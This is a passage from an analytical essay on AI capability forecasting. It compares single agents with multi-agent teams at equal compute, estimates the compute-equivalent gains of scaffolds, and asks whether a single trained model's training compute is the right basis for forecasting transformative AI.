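*PACE* (2026) uses invented numbers to show why token budgets matter when comparing a single agent with a team. In its example, a single agent scores 60% with 500 tokens and a team scores 70% with 3,600, so the team seems 10 points better. But if the single agent used the same 3,600 tokens to make several attempts and took the most common answer, it might score 72%, 2 points more than the team.

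*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts. It used four models and gave single agents and teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team, in which agents debated, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, single agents scored 42.6% and the best teams about 42%. Teams were clearly ahead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

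They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that one team member passes to another. Since M comes entirely from C,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A perfect reasoner with the full context can therefore do at least as well as one that only has the messages. Real models don't use their context perfectly, though. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, a team that worked through the question in steps did better than the single agent. The inequality also doesn't apply when team members collect new information, as Anthropic's subagents do when they read web pages that a single agent would never have reached.

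Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, tested a team of a planner, an executor and a critic that all ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The team and a single agent had the same number of model calls for improving their prompts, but the team made 1.8 times as many calls during the test. The team won 76.9% of ALFWorld's household games and the single agent won 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). Larger models might make better use of separate roles.

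*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that organising agents into teams can help. The researchers compared 100 agents working alone with ten teams of ten, whose members could read and post notes on a shared forum. All the agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B in Codex and had 12 hours each on 12 hard tasks, including formal proofs and code for graphics processors. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. The best team beat the best lone agent on 10 of the 12 tasks, and teams scored 27% higher on average. On one task, formalising a proof of Carleson's theorem, the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

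A simple formula explains why ten good attempts can beat 100 weaker ones. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is about

μ + σa(N)

where a(N) is 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a machine learning task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. Going from ten attempts to 100 adds less than one standard deviation, while the teams started more than two of the lone agents' standard deviations ahead.

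Extra computation can't explain this advantage, since both arrangements had the same number of agents for the same time. On the machine learning task, an average team of ten also beat the best of ten lone agents, which scored 69.1. Team members built on each other's discoveries, and in one run six of eight teammates adopted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. But copying can make a large team settle on one idea too early. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it.

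Teams did worse when a manager was added. With one agent assigning all the work and the others no longer able to read each other's notes, teams did worse than lone agents on all three tasks with results. Differences between the tasks probably explain why this seems to contradict Anthropic's experience. Compiling a list of board members can be split into independent parts, whereas agents trying to speed up the same code benefit from seeing what has already worked. The way a team is organised therefore has an effect separate from the model's, and it can lower a score as well as raise it.

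### Strong and cheap models in one team

Teams that mix stronger and weaker models show which jobs need the stronger one. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) built teams from three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol (the strongest), Terra and Luna (the weakest). They tested the teams on ProgramBench, where helper agents had added about five points in Hu and colleagues' tests. All-Sol teams beat a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. The single agent made only about 20 tool calls per task, so it might have achieved some of the teams' gain by working longer.

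When all the workers were Luna, changing the lead agent from Luna to Terra raised the team's score by 20.9%, and changing it from Terra to Sol raised it by another 15.4%. A Terra lead with Luna workers still scored 10.3% below Sol working alone. Using cheap workers to investigate the original program before the lead agent wrote any code provided 47.5% of the gain from an all-Sol team for 13.9% of its extra cost. When Luna workers wrote the code instead, the team did worse than Sol alone.

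Kim and colleagues found that strong subagents mattered more than a strong lead agent in web research, the opposite of Samway and colleagues' result. The two findings are consistent if the better model should do the part of the work that the answer depends on most. Subagents find the facts in web research, and the lead agent writes the program in Samway and colleagues' best arrangement.

The workers' scaffold can matter as well. *SoL-Pi* (2026) reports a contest in which agents had two hours to make a piece of code run in as few processor cycles as possible. A single Sol agent reached 1,333 cycles for $39. A Sol coordinator with 20 Luna workers in the ordinary Pi scaffold reached 1,366 for $82. With a more efficient version of Pi, the same combination of models reached 1,127 for $60. Each figure comes from one run, so the small difference between the first two may be chance.

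Teams can sometimes make up for a weaker model. Wang and colleagues compared teams of Qwen3.8-27B with GPT-5.6 Sol agents at the same price, and the Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks. On the Carleson task, eight Qwen teams scored 52.0 for the cost of five Sol agents, compared with 47.9 for the best Sol agent. Inference compute and organisation replaced some of the advantage of a stronger model, but this approach depends on having a program that can pick out the best attempt, which many kinds of work lack.

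Teams of agents still help when the underlying model improves, but mainly on harder tasks. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen, teams added little on tasks that a single agent could already do well but still added a lot on harder ones. Scaffolds followed the same pattern on SWE-bench and ProgramBench. As models improve, the tasks on which a team is worth using become harder, so the benefit measured on any fixed benchmark will tend to shrink even if teams remain just as useful on tasks near the limit of what models can do.

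## How much training compute a scaffold is worth

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) converts a scaffold's gain in benchmark points into a unit that can be used in forecasts based on training compute. For any technique applied after training, it is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to produce the same improvement. If a scaffold has a CEG of 10, a model running in it scores as well as a model of the same family with ten times the training compute does without the scaffold.

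### From benchmark points to compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out how to estimate a CEG. Start with a model whose training took compute C, and measure its score with and without the technique. Then estimate C′, the training compute that would reach the higher score without the technique. The CEG is C′ / C. To find C′, researchers can fit a curve P = f(C) to the scores of several models that don't use the technique, and read it backwards:

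CEG = f⁻¹(P*) / C

where P* is the score with the technique.

Suppose three models trained with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP score 20%, 35% and 50% on a test when run in the same plain scaffold. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. A better scaffold raises the middle model from 35% to 44%. That nine-point gain is 9/15 of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10^(9/15), or about 4. If a tenfold increase added only 5 points, the same nine points would have a CEG of 10^(9/5), or about 63. A high CEG can therefore mean that the technique works well, or that extra training compute barely raises scores on the test.

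Often there are too few models to fit a curve. In those cases, Davidson and colleagues looked for a small model that used the technique and beat a larger model that didn't. The ratio of the two models' training compute gives a lower bound on the CEG.

### The estimates from 2023

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took published results for 14 techniques, including these six:

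| Technique | CEG | Inference cost (multiple of original) |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic, 1 on translation | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, about 2 on two others | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought (asking for step-by-step reasoning) | Over 9 on several tests | Up to 10 |
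| LATS (an agent scaffold) | Over 10 on programming problems | About 80 |
| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on maths problems | 200 |
| InstructGPT (training on human instructions and ratings) | Over 3,900 on human preference, none on many language tests | 1 |

Most of the 14 had a CEG above 5 on at least one test, and many were above 20. Any fine-tuning they needed typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. But not all of these figures describe scaffolds. Toolformer and InstructGPT train the network further, so their gains come from changing the underlying model.

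Davidson and colleagues classed three of their entries as scaffolding, but had enough data to estimate a CEG for only one, LATS (Language Agent Tree Search). At each step, LATS has the model propose several actions, tries them, and has the model judge the results and reflect on failures. It then continues from the most promising branch. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outscored GPT-4 with a basic prompt. OpenAI hadn't published the training compute for either model, but Davidson and colleagues guessed that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much as GPT-3.5, and so put the CEG above 10.

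Davidson and colleagues also estimated a CEG of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions. GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, and LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, which gives 10^(39/15). The estimate is extremely fragile, as they acknowledge, because it extends a line through two models' scores far beyond the better score. If the gap between the models had been 20 points instead of 15, the estimate would have been about 90.

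### Extra inference compute

LATS could use up to 80 times as much inference compute as a single attempt, because it explored five branches at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each branch. That extra compute may explain the whole tenfold gain. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, ten times more inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. By that rule, 80 times more inference would help as much as 9 to 80 times more pretraining, so a CEG a little above 10 is within the range expected from the extra inference alone. The scaffold still contributes, since a model can't make good use of 80 times the compute without some way of organising the work.

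MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example of the same trade. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000, or one fourteenth as many. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts the trade's useful range at a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond that.

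Newer scaffold comparisons have the same problem. Rodionov's higher-scoring versions on ARC-AGI-3 also used more tokens at every setting. He suggests that telling an agent to report a difficulty may itself make the agent reason more when it is unsure.

### Other weaknesses of CEG estimates

The choice of models can change a CEG severalfold. The CEG of 9 for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. That made extra compute look less useful than it was and inflated the CEG. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with other models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless answer. The new tests were also less mathematical, which probably explains part of the drop from 9.

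Selection also pushes the estimates up. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well, and Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest CEG they found on each benchmark. Multiplying the CEGs of several techniques may overstate their combined gain, because a second technique may fix the same mistakes as the first.

Without a scaffold, a model can't browse a website or run a program, however much training it has had, so C′ doesn't exist for tasks that require these actions. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a related case, in which a model can carry out every step of a scaffold's procedure but can't represent the whole procedure alone. Its experiments, on nested brackets and the puzzle game Sokoban, tested whether a network of the same size could be trained to imitate the model and scaffold together. If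 the same is true of practical tasks, matching some scaffolds could take an enormous increase in training compute, or be impossible.

Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent scaffolds instead of comparing an agent with a bare model. METR's 2024 study of GPT-4 allows a crude version of this comparison. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 added about 26 points on METR's agent tasks, and METR's work on its scaffold added 8. If GPT-4 took ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scaffold work had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10^(8/26), or about 2. The uncertainty in the 8 points alone gives a range of 1 to about 4. The true value would be higher if part of GPT-4's lead came from better training methods. The estimate of 2 is still far below the figure for LATS, and it comes from tasks much closer to what people use agents for.

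### Later estimates

The main later estimate concerns a change to the model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pretraining OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models and got a CEG of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, centred on about 10.

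Longer answers again account for part of the gain. Epoch AI made a similar estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. In that estimate, the training and the longer reasoning contributed about equally, so a tenfold total gain would be roughly threefold from each, multiplied together. With extended reasoning turned on, the model produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

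*Three Roles, One Model* (2026) reports a scaffold result of the kind Davidson and colleagues collected. Its scaffold used Qwen3-8B as the main agent, as a summariser of the context and as a separate corrector, which roughly doubled the model's score on AppWorld's simulated apps. With the scaffold, Qwen3-8B scored 8.9%, above the 7.1% of DeepSeek-Coder 33B. The ratio of the two models' sizes, about 4, is not a reliable lower bound on the scaffold's CEG, because the models come from different companies and Qwen3-8B is much newer. Developers often train small models on very large amounts of text, so Qwen3-8B may even have used more training compute than the larger model.

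A proper estimate needs a controlled experiment. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* compared how much training compute a small version of GPT-2 needed to predict text equally well with and without various design changes. A similar experiment for scaffolds would take a family of models with known training compute and run each one in both a plain and an elaborate scaffold. No such study of modern agents seems to have been published, and companies rarely disclose the training compute of their best models.

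### A hundredfold difference in cost

*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, measures how much training compute a scaffold saves. It uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records agents' accuracy and cost. The leaderboard's first version, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, covered 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000 in total. *Just a Wrapper?* uses a later version with 18 models. Each model typically ran in a specialist scaffold built for the benchmark and in one generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

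For each scaffold, Gundlach and colleagues plotted the lowest cost at which any model reached a given accuracy. In some cases, the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The gaps were especially clear on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of published computational research.

This seems to conflict with the leaderboard's earlier results, in which the generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons that used the same model, but the generalist scaffold was also usually less accurate. Suppose a cheap model scores 30% for $4 in the specialist scaffold and 20% for $3 in the generalist one. If only a model that costs $400 to run can reach 30% in the generalist scaffold, the specialist is 100 times cheaper at equal accuracy, even though it costs $1 more with the cheap model. Model prices differ enough for this to happen. Claude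 Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents.

Gundlach and colleagues liken the hundredfold gap to two years of model progress, assuming that better algorithms make a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year. That assumption comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which three of them co-wrote, but the paper supports a lower figure. It tracked the cost of reaching fixed scores on science, mathematics and programming tests from April 2024 to November 2025. Prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because hardware got cheaper and providers competed harder. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the researchers looked at open models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can host them, and adjusted for hardware prices. They estimated that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about 3 a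 year.

A hundredfold saving equals two years of price declines at tenfold a year, but just over four years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. The rate of price decline also depended heavily on the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest, so the same saving would equal anything from 16 months to almost nine years. None of these figures fully measures model progress, because the best available scores also rise over two years, and reaching an old score more cheaply doesn't raise the best score.

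### The regression

Gundlach and colleagues also concluded from the leaderboard data that scaffolds explain more of the variation in price-performance than models do. They began with this regression:

logit(score) = a + b log(price) + benchmark effect

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point tends to be harder to gain. The benchmark effect accounts for differences in difficulty between benchmarks. This baseline had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so price and benchmark explained about 52% of the variation, after a penalty for the number of variables. Adding a term for each scaffold to the baseline raised the adjusted R² more than adding a term for each model did.

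The 0.519 comes from a regression that doesn't include scaffolds, so it isn't the scaffolds' share. Including price also lowers the share attributed to models, because better models usually cost more. If one model costs ten times as much as another and scores higher by exactly the amount the price trend predicts, the regression attributes the whole difference to price. The crossed experiments split up accuracy alone, so their shares aren't comparable with this result.

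The scaffold terms could also fit the data more freely than the model terms. Most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so scaffold terms could differ from one benchmark to another. Each model had a single term for all the benchmarks, so a model that was excellent at programming and poor at browsing got a term in between. Claude Code's exceptionally good results on CORE-Bench came from Claude models, so the scaffold's term may partly reflect how good those models are.

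The comparison is mostly between specialist scaffolds and one generalist. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many of the specialist scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools, and they would presumably look worse against a stronger generalist. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. The leaderboard team had found and excluded an extreme case, a scaffold for airline customer service whose worked examples included test questions.

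The nine models in the original study were also released within about nine months of one another, which, as in the crossed experiments, makes the choice of model look less important. Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass, and had Claude Opus carry out and review the analysis under their guidance. Their analysis is reasonable evidence that a poor choice of scaffold can waste a lot of money, but weak evidence about whether models or scaffolds matter more in general.

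### Cheaper inference and training compute

A developer pays for training once and for inference every time the model runs. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains that a developer can train a smaller model on more data than usual, which takes more training compute to reach the same quality but makes each run cheaper. A fall in the cost of running a model may therefore result from a larger training run.

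Suppose an agent scores 40% at a cost of $1 per task. One new scaffold raises the score to 55% but costs $80 per task. Another keeps the score at 40% and cuts the cost to 1 cent. The expensive scaffold might have a CEG of 10, while the cheap one has a CEG of 1, because the model already scores 40% without extra training. By Gundlach and colleagues' measure, the cheap scaffold is a 100-fold improvement, and the expensive one may be worse value than a better model. Only the expensive scaffold reaches a score that would otherwise have required more training, so only it could bring a compute-based forecast forward.

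Savings can still improve performance if the user spends them on longer runs or more attempts. By Forethought's rule, spending a hundredfold saving on extra inference could improve performance as much as increasing pretraining compute 10 to 100 times. But extra inference doesn't always help agents. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* results, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

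Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a mathematical reason why cheap inference can't make up for missing abilities. In his model of AI research, human researchers and AI systems share out a range of tasks that all contribute to the result. If AI can do a fraction α of the tasks, then even unlimited inference compute can't raise research output above

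L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is what the human researchers produce without AI, and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, an AI that can do half the tasks can multiply output by at most about 6, however cheap it is to run. If it can do 80% of the tasks, the limit is about 62.

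## Whether the single trained model is the right unit for forecasting

The case for forecasting from a single model's training compute has two premises: the underlying model limits what agents can do, and a model's capability depends mainly on how much compute goes into training it. The compute needed to train one model is the right thing to forecast only if both are true.

Even when the underlying model limits an agent's performance, a larger pretraining run isn't always needed to improve it. GPT-4 completed 5% of METR's agent tasks straight after pretraining, and 30% after the further training OpenAI did before releasing it.

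Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* states the second premise, calling the availability of useful compute the most important factor in AI progress. It estimates a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

### What Cotra allowed for

Cotra's 2020 report describes the single large model, or "big model path", as one of many routes to transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes her reasons for basing a forecast on it. She argued that by the time one huge model is affordable, somebody will plausibly develop transformative AI "through that route or any cheaper route". Her example of another route was an economic transition driven by many different technologies.

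On this reading, the date for the big model path is a soft upper bound. A scaffold that got the same work out of a smaller model would be cheaper, and would bring the real date forward without contradicting the forecast. But Cotra preferred to read her dates as "a rough central estimate", because in the near term a lack of datasets, robustness testing or regulation could delay transformative AI even if the compute was affordable. Over many decades, she thought, somebody would probably find an entirely different path.

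The bound also depends on the big model path working at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist Karnofsky was answering, doubted that it would. Before GPT-4 existed, he predicted that scaling up the GPT design would stop helping much at around GPT-4's level. Models have since gone far beyond that level, although developers also train them in ways he wasn't describing. His other objection, which has held up better, was to ask what would happen if the first successful design had "a significant component that isn't a neural network". Today's agents do have such a component, which Cotra's formula leaves out.

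Her estimate does include some scaffolding indirectly. She told Filan that she pictured something like a virtual human who could do a remote worker's job. A remote worker has a computer, files and a way to contact colleagues, so the comparison already includes basic tools, and adding a separate gain for them would count them twice.

Cotra also considered scaffolds that developers might use during training. They could train a model on short reasoning steps, have a program combine many steps into a long argument or a tree search, and then train the model to imitate the result. This would shorten the effective horizon H and so reduce training compute, which is proportional to H in her formula. For example, she estimated that training a fairly small model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a horizon of one hour. If one-minute steps were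 enough, it would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

In Cotra's view, one model could be transformative by itself only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as people do. ARC-AGI-3 tests a similar ability, and GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the scaffold preserved its memory. So the ability she considered most important can depend partly on software outside the model.

Cotra's effective horizon is how long training takes to give useful feedback, while METR's time horizon is the length of task an agent can complete. A model that learned from feedback every few minutes might still finish a 27-hour task if it, or its scaffold, could combine enough short steps. We therefore can't tell directly from METR's results which of Cotra's horizons is right.

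By 2022, Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. One reason was that she no longer thought the first transformative model had to do almost everything a remote worker could. Automating most AI research might be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up work on everything else. That might require a smaller model with a shorter training horizon. She still used the single model as the unit for forecasting, but lowered the capability it needed.

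### What else changes with a new model

Most evidence that better models make better agents comes from replacing one model release with the next. As in METR's time-horizon comparisons, these upgrades combine larger training runs with better algorithms, different data, more reinforcement learning and more inference compute, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from training compute alone.

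Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives a rough breakdown of the growth in effective compute, based on figures from Epoch AI. The compute available for the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms made a given amount of compute about three times as productive each year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 10.7-fold a year before rounding.

On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for about 54% of that growth and algorithms for 46%. By this measure, only about half of a year's progress in models comes from larger training runs. The two contributions can't be fully separated, because researchers need compute to discover and test better algorithms. The estimate also leaves out the extra inference compute that newer models use.

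Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. Her main source measured how much less compute newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network. By 2019, the best one needed 44 times less. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other.

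Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) test training compute as a predictor more directly in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Using 38 language models and six tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, they predicted the scores of newer models from those of older ones. Some of their methods predicted test scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, such as an Elo rating based on which of two models' replies people preferred, or a measure combining the models' results on several benchmarks.

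The table shows the typical error for the leading models, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

| Starting point | Straight to score | Through Elo rating | Through combined benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-step methods. It reflects progress in algorithms as well as larger training runs, though it doesn't itself make a model more capable. Pimpale and colleagues counted only pretraining compute, which leaves out the compute used in later training and inference. The forecast errors are also noisy, because few of the 38 models were the best of their time.

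Training compute was still a better predictor than release date when the researchers predicted scores for all the models, not only the leading ones. The error was 0.102 with training compute and 0.146 with release date. Companies release small and large models in the same month, and a date can't distinguish them. The second premise is therefore reasonable if it means that training compute is a major cause of capability, but too strong if it means that compute alone can predict it.

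### How far a scaffold moves the date

Suppose that the training compute somebody can afford grows by a factor of g each year, and that a scaffold has a compute-equivalent gain of s. The scaffold then brings a capability forward by

log s / log g

years. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a fixed tenfold gain is worth about 1.5 years. Every later capability that benefits equally also arrives 1.5 years earlier, but progress from one capability to the next is no faster.

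A scaffold gain that keeps growing does change the growth rate. If the gain rises steadily from 1 to 10 over five years, it grows by a factor of 10^(1/5), or about 1.58, each year. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, effective compute then grows about 7.1-fold a year.

The 4.5-fold annual growth rate is a little higher than recent estimates. The think tank CNAS (2024) reported that compute for the largest models was doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year, and called the growth unsustainable. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 3.6-fold a year. The table compares several rates.

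| Yearly growth without scaffold gains | Time saved by a fixed tenfold gain | Yearly growth if the gain rises from 1 to 10 over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's assumptions after 2025) | 2.5 years | 4.0-fold |
| 3.6-fold (recent training compute) | 1.8 years | 5.7-fold |
| 4.5-fold | 1.5 years | 7.1-fold |
| 10.7-fold (recent effective compute) | 1.0 year | 17-fold |

A scaffold saves more time when compute grows more slowly. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year because companies could no longer afford such large increases, a tenfold gain would save almost six years.

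A rising scaffold gain makes a capability arrive sooner than a fixed gain would only if it keeps rising. Suppose a capability needs a million times more training compute than anyone can afford today. If affordable compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the capability arrives in 9.2 years. If scaffold gains also rise to tenfold over five years and then stop, it arrives in 7.7 years, the same as with a tenfold gain from the start. If they keep growing at the same rate, it arrives in 7.0 years.

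A scaffold's compute-equivalent gain can also shrink. If it fell from 10 to 1 over five years, agents using the scaffold would improve as if training compute were growing only 2.8-fold a year. The gaps between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified are narrowing, roughly as one would expect if gains were shrinking, but ProgramBench results show little sign of this. No published series tracks compute-equivalent gains over time, so whether to assume a fixed, rising or shrinking gain is mostly a guess.

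A single tenfold gain from a scaffold only modestly changes a forecast that covers decades. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's forecast had to cross about twelve orders of magnitude of compute. That would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, the rate she had expected for effective compute, and about 12 years at the actual rate of 10.7-fold. Underestimating algorithmic progress therefore caused a much larger error in her forecast than ignoring a tenfold scaffold gain would have. But someone predicting what agents will do next year could easily go wrong by missing a scaffold that saves 18 months.

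Scaffolds could have a larger effect if they changed the kind of training a model needs. Cotra's estimate for training with long horizons centres on about 10³⁷ FLOP, and her medium-horizon estimate on about 3 × 10³⁴. If breaking work into shorter pieces made the medium-horizon estimate the right one, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 300. That reduction equals almost four years of growth at 4.5-fold a year, or more than six at 2.5-fold. The evidence from agents is much weaker on this point, because existing benchmarks measure the performance of trained models, not how much training a transformative model would need.

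### Forecasts at low and high elicitation

A forecast can also treat the amount of scaffold work as a separate variable. Scaffold work is a form of elicitation, the effort put into getting a fixed model to perform as well as it can. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for agents in a simple scaffold and another for the best agents anyone had built.

A simple scaffold gave the model a shell, Python and a file editor, and ended each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

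The 29-point gap probably overstates what elaborate scaffolding added. Anthropic's simple scaffold had reached 49%, so more than half of the gap may come from differences between simple setups. Different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet could also explain part of it. The best public scaffolds typically used more inference compute, and many had instructions written specifically for the benchmark.

For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used two equations:

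rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

The first extends the trend in the leading models' Elo ratings. The second converts a rating into a benchmark score using σ, an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0% and 100%. The low-elicitation forecast used 17 models in the simple scaffold. The high-elicitation forecast added the best scores from public leaderboards.

"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by January 2026, agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. The first forecast was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, which has fewer tools than the paper's simple scaffold. Even if the high-elicitation forecast had been right, the gap between a simple scaffold and the best one would have been about 10 points instead of the predicted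 33.

The comparison is imperfect because mini-SWE-agent may have allowed runs longer than the 50-message limit. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their method didn't account for growth in inference compute and might be too conservative. But a 23-point error is large, most likely because developers trained newer models to do more of this work without help. An Elo rating based on people's preferences between chat replies would reflect that kind of improvement slowly.

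The same forecasts can show how much time a better scaffold saved. The low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 was 54%, below the 62.2% that a public scaffold had reached with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by early 2025. The forecast therefore implied that good scaffolding was equivalent to more than 11 months of model progress. But Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, solved 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent, so the advantage lasted about half a year at most. Effective compute would have grown roughly threefold in that time at Epoch AI's rate.

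Pimpale and colleagues predicted a smaller gap on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, with 55% at low elicitation and 66% at high elicitation. They thought this was because people had put much less effort into scaffolds for Cybench. The gap between low and high elicitation partly measures how hard people have worked on scaffolds, so a small gap can mean either that scaffolds don't help or that nobody has built a good one yet.

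Other results differ on how much changing the scaffold disrupts forecasts. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which predictions of exact scores got worse when the scaffold changed but the ranking of agents stayed stable. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing scaffolds substantially reordered models on most of their benchmarks, though the ranking barely changed on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Even a stable ranking isn't enough to forecast when an agent will reach a particular score.

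### Effective compute

Forecasters can allow for better algorithms without giving up the single model. They define effective compute as

E = C × A

where C is the physical training compute and A is how much further a FLOP goes than it did in some base year. A model with 10²⁷ FLOP of physical compute and algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute.

Tom Davidson, who also led the 2023 study of compute-equivalent gains, used this approach in his *Takeoff speeds report* that year. His model includes rising investment and the automation of work by AI. As AI takes over more research, it helps produce better algorithms, so growth in effective compute can speed up. Astral Codex Ten reports that adding this kind of feedback moved the median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly whatever people can) from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox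 replaced the model's inputs with Epoch AI's figures in 2025, the date moved to 2030.

Adding a factor S for scaffolds, so that E = C × A × S, works only if S is about the same for every model and task. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many algorithmic improvements help nearly all models by similar amounts. One of their examples is flash attention, a faster way to carry out one of the main calculations in a language model. The effects of scaffolds vary more. On GAIA, switching from the general scaffold to a specialist one helped some models and hurt others, but on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data-driven scientific work, a scaffold that had models debug their own code made all of them more accurate and cheaper to run.

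Researchers also risk double counting if they estimate A from benchmark scores and the newer models ran in better scaffolds, because A then already includes part of the scaffolds' contribution. Effective compute is a clear improvement on physical compute because progress in algorithms has been large. Adding a single number for scaffolds is harder to justify, though a range would be better than assuming that their gain is always 1.

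### Copies of one model and inference compute

The single trained model can still be the unit when many copies of it run together, because Cotra's definition includes the copies. She described the model to Filan as "replicated everywhere, used everywhere". A team of identical agents needs no additional training compute, although its scaffold might let each copy be less capable than a lone agent would need to be.

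Cotra's figures also suggest that anyone who could afford to train the model could afford to run a very large workforce of copies. She puts the compute for human-speed work at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, so one copy working without a break for a year uses about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A training run of 10³² FLOP therefore takes as much compute as running roughly 300 million copies for a year.

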